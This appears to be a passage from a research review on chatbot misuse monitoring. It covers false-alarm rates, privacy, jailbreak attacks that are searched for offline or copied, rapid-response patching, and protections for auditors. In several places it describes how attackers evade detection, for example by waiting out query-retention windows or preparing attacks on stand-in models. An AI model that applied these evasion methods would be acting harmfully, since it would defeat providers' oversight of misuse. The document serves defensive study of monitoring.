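The detector was effective on 14 combinations of attacker and ordinary traffic, whether a window held queries from one user or many. This is encouraging for providers who face many coordinated accounts. But copying a model takes many queries, whereas a few dozen questions spread through a popular chatbot's traffic would hardly change the averages.

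### False alarms and privacy

A user loses one reply when a message is flagged by mistake, but can lose the whole service when an account is banned by mistake. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, argue that researchers should report how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, because an operator can tolerate stopping or investigating only a small share of innocent traffic. Their tests, which cover AI agents within single conversations, allow a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a provider that banned accounts at that rate would ban up to 100,000 of every million innocent users.

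A longer history also gives an innocent user more chances to trigger an alarm. If each query has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a user who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. If the provider waits for ten alarms before banning an account, that user's chance of a wrongful ban drops below one in a million.

However, errors are unlikely to be independent, because toxicity classifiers over-flag some subjects. People who often write about minorities, for example, collect flags much faster than others. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of someone's messages, that person collects ten flags in about 200 messages, so a bias that looks modest in a test of single messages can determine who gets banned.

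Keeping histories also creates a privacy risk. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn against storing queries for longer than necessary, and their detector keeps only the list of numbers for each picture. Such a list probably protects text less well, because it must preserve much of what a question was about to identify a reworded version. Conversations with a chatbot may also include medical, legal or family matters that users would not want anyone to review. Linking accounts requires still more personal data, and colleagues who share a network or a payment card may look like one attacker.

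The sooner a provider deletes query histories, the less time an attacker has to wait to avoid detection. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate the delay for an attacker who knows which queries would trigger a detection and, before each one, waits until the earlier queries have been deleted. If the provider keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise cause 97 detections takes more than a year, while one that requires only two waits takes little more than a week.

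### Searching on the victim or arriving with a finished message

How much monitoring can achieve depends on where the attacker does the work. The table compares some of the attacks from earlier sections.

| Attack | Queries to the victim | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's automated search | 660,000 or 800,000 | An enormous number of attempts, many of them flagged |
| ToxicBuddy, closed world | A million forum posts | An enormous number of messages, about 28% of them toxic |
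| Bandit attack, exploring on the victim | 9,036 | Thousands of harmful requests |
| ToxicBuddy, open world | 9 to 31 on average before a success | A few pointed questions, most of them non-toxic |
| A working jailbreak copied from someone else | One or a few | One or a few requests, perhaps with no flag |

UK AISI recommends that companies defend against its attack by monitoring across many interactions, because better filters on single interactions may not be enough. It expects that the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts, which are not exempt from bans. A provider has a good chance of noticing any of the first three attacks in the table, but it would have very little evidence for detecting the last two.

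An attacker who prepares on a stand-in model can search for a working attack on a computer that the provider can't see. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their detector cannot catch an attack prepared entirely offline, so they combined it with retraining. They trained the classifier on misleading pictures prepared on several other models. This cut one transferred attack's success rate from 73.8% to 14.4%, which is about the retrained classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures. However, the retraining had nearly doubled that error rate, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

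Safety training could play the same role for a chatbot. It lowers the success rate of a prepared message without needing any record of who sent it. The attacker then has to send more messages, which gives monitoring more evidence of the attack.

### Patching after the first success

A provider that missed the preparation for an attack can still learn from the result. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose that companies rely less on defences meant to stop every attack in advance, and instead watch for jailbreaks that work and quickly block others like them. They mention that people publicly broke a leading defence of the first kind within hours of its release.

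In their tests, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 variations on one successful jailbreak for other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the variations and harmless messages, and adjusted its threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged.

They tested this with six families of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open models. After the filter had seen one example from each family, the average success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unfamiliar variants. Reductions of that size would cut a 50% success rate to 0.2% and 3.2%, respectively. A simpler patch that searched for patterns in the text also worked well against attacks of the same kind, but its performance dropped more against variants. Generating more variations helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

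The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. But the harmless messages used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped keep the increase small.

Patching reduces the advantage of preparing an attack message in advance, because the attacker has to find a variant once the message stops working. The provider can see any queries the attacker sends to the chatbot during that search, and a substitute model without the new filter predicts the chatbot's responses less accurately than it did before the patch. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a related defence that stores the features of known attacks so that it can recognise them quickly when they recur.

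The provider has to notice the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues assume that it can do so after the reply has gone out. If 200 people a day each use a shared jailbreak once and the patch takes three days, they will use it 600 times before the patch is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI developed measures against UK AISI's attack after a private warning, but UK AISI points out that its attack is a general search procedure, so blocking the messages it has already found does not end the threat.

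The tests also covered only forbidden assistance, and this kind of patch is poorly suited to ToxicBuddy. ToxicBuddy's questions look harmless, so an input filter trained on them would learn to block other harmless-looking questions. The operator would probably do better to use the toxic exchange in the model's safety training, though this takes longer than updating a filter.

### Auditors under the same rules

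Researchers who test a live chatbot risk the same bans as attackers, and they need more queries. An attacker can stop at the first toxic reply, but an auditor has to estimate how often such replies occur. To measure a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,100 queries

and about 33 of those would draw toxic replies. Si and colleagues could send even more because they ran the chatbots themselves. On a commercial service, monitoring would be more likely to stop an audit of this size than an attacker who needs 30 queries. The auditor also works under their own name and can't simply open another account.

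In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research that follows agreed rules. AI companies would promise not to take legal action against these researchers or suspend their accounts. The protection against suspension matters more here, because a ban can end an audit without a lawsuit.

In practice, access depends largely on individual arrangements. UK AISI's testers, whose accounts were exempt from bans, work for a government and cooperate with the companies. Anthropic's public tests of its classifiers concerned weapons, so they are of little use to someone who wants to measure racist replies to ordinary questions.

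Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans can show how well the filters work, but not how soon an ordinary attacker would lose access. To measure that, a company would have to let some auditors use normal accounts, tell them afterwards when its monitoring detected them, and restore their access.
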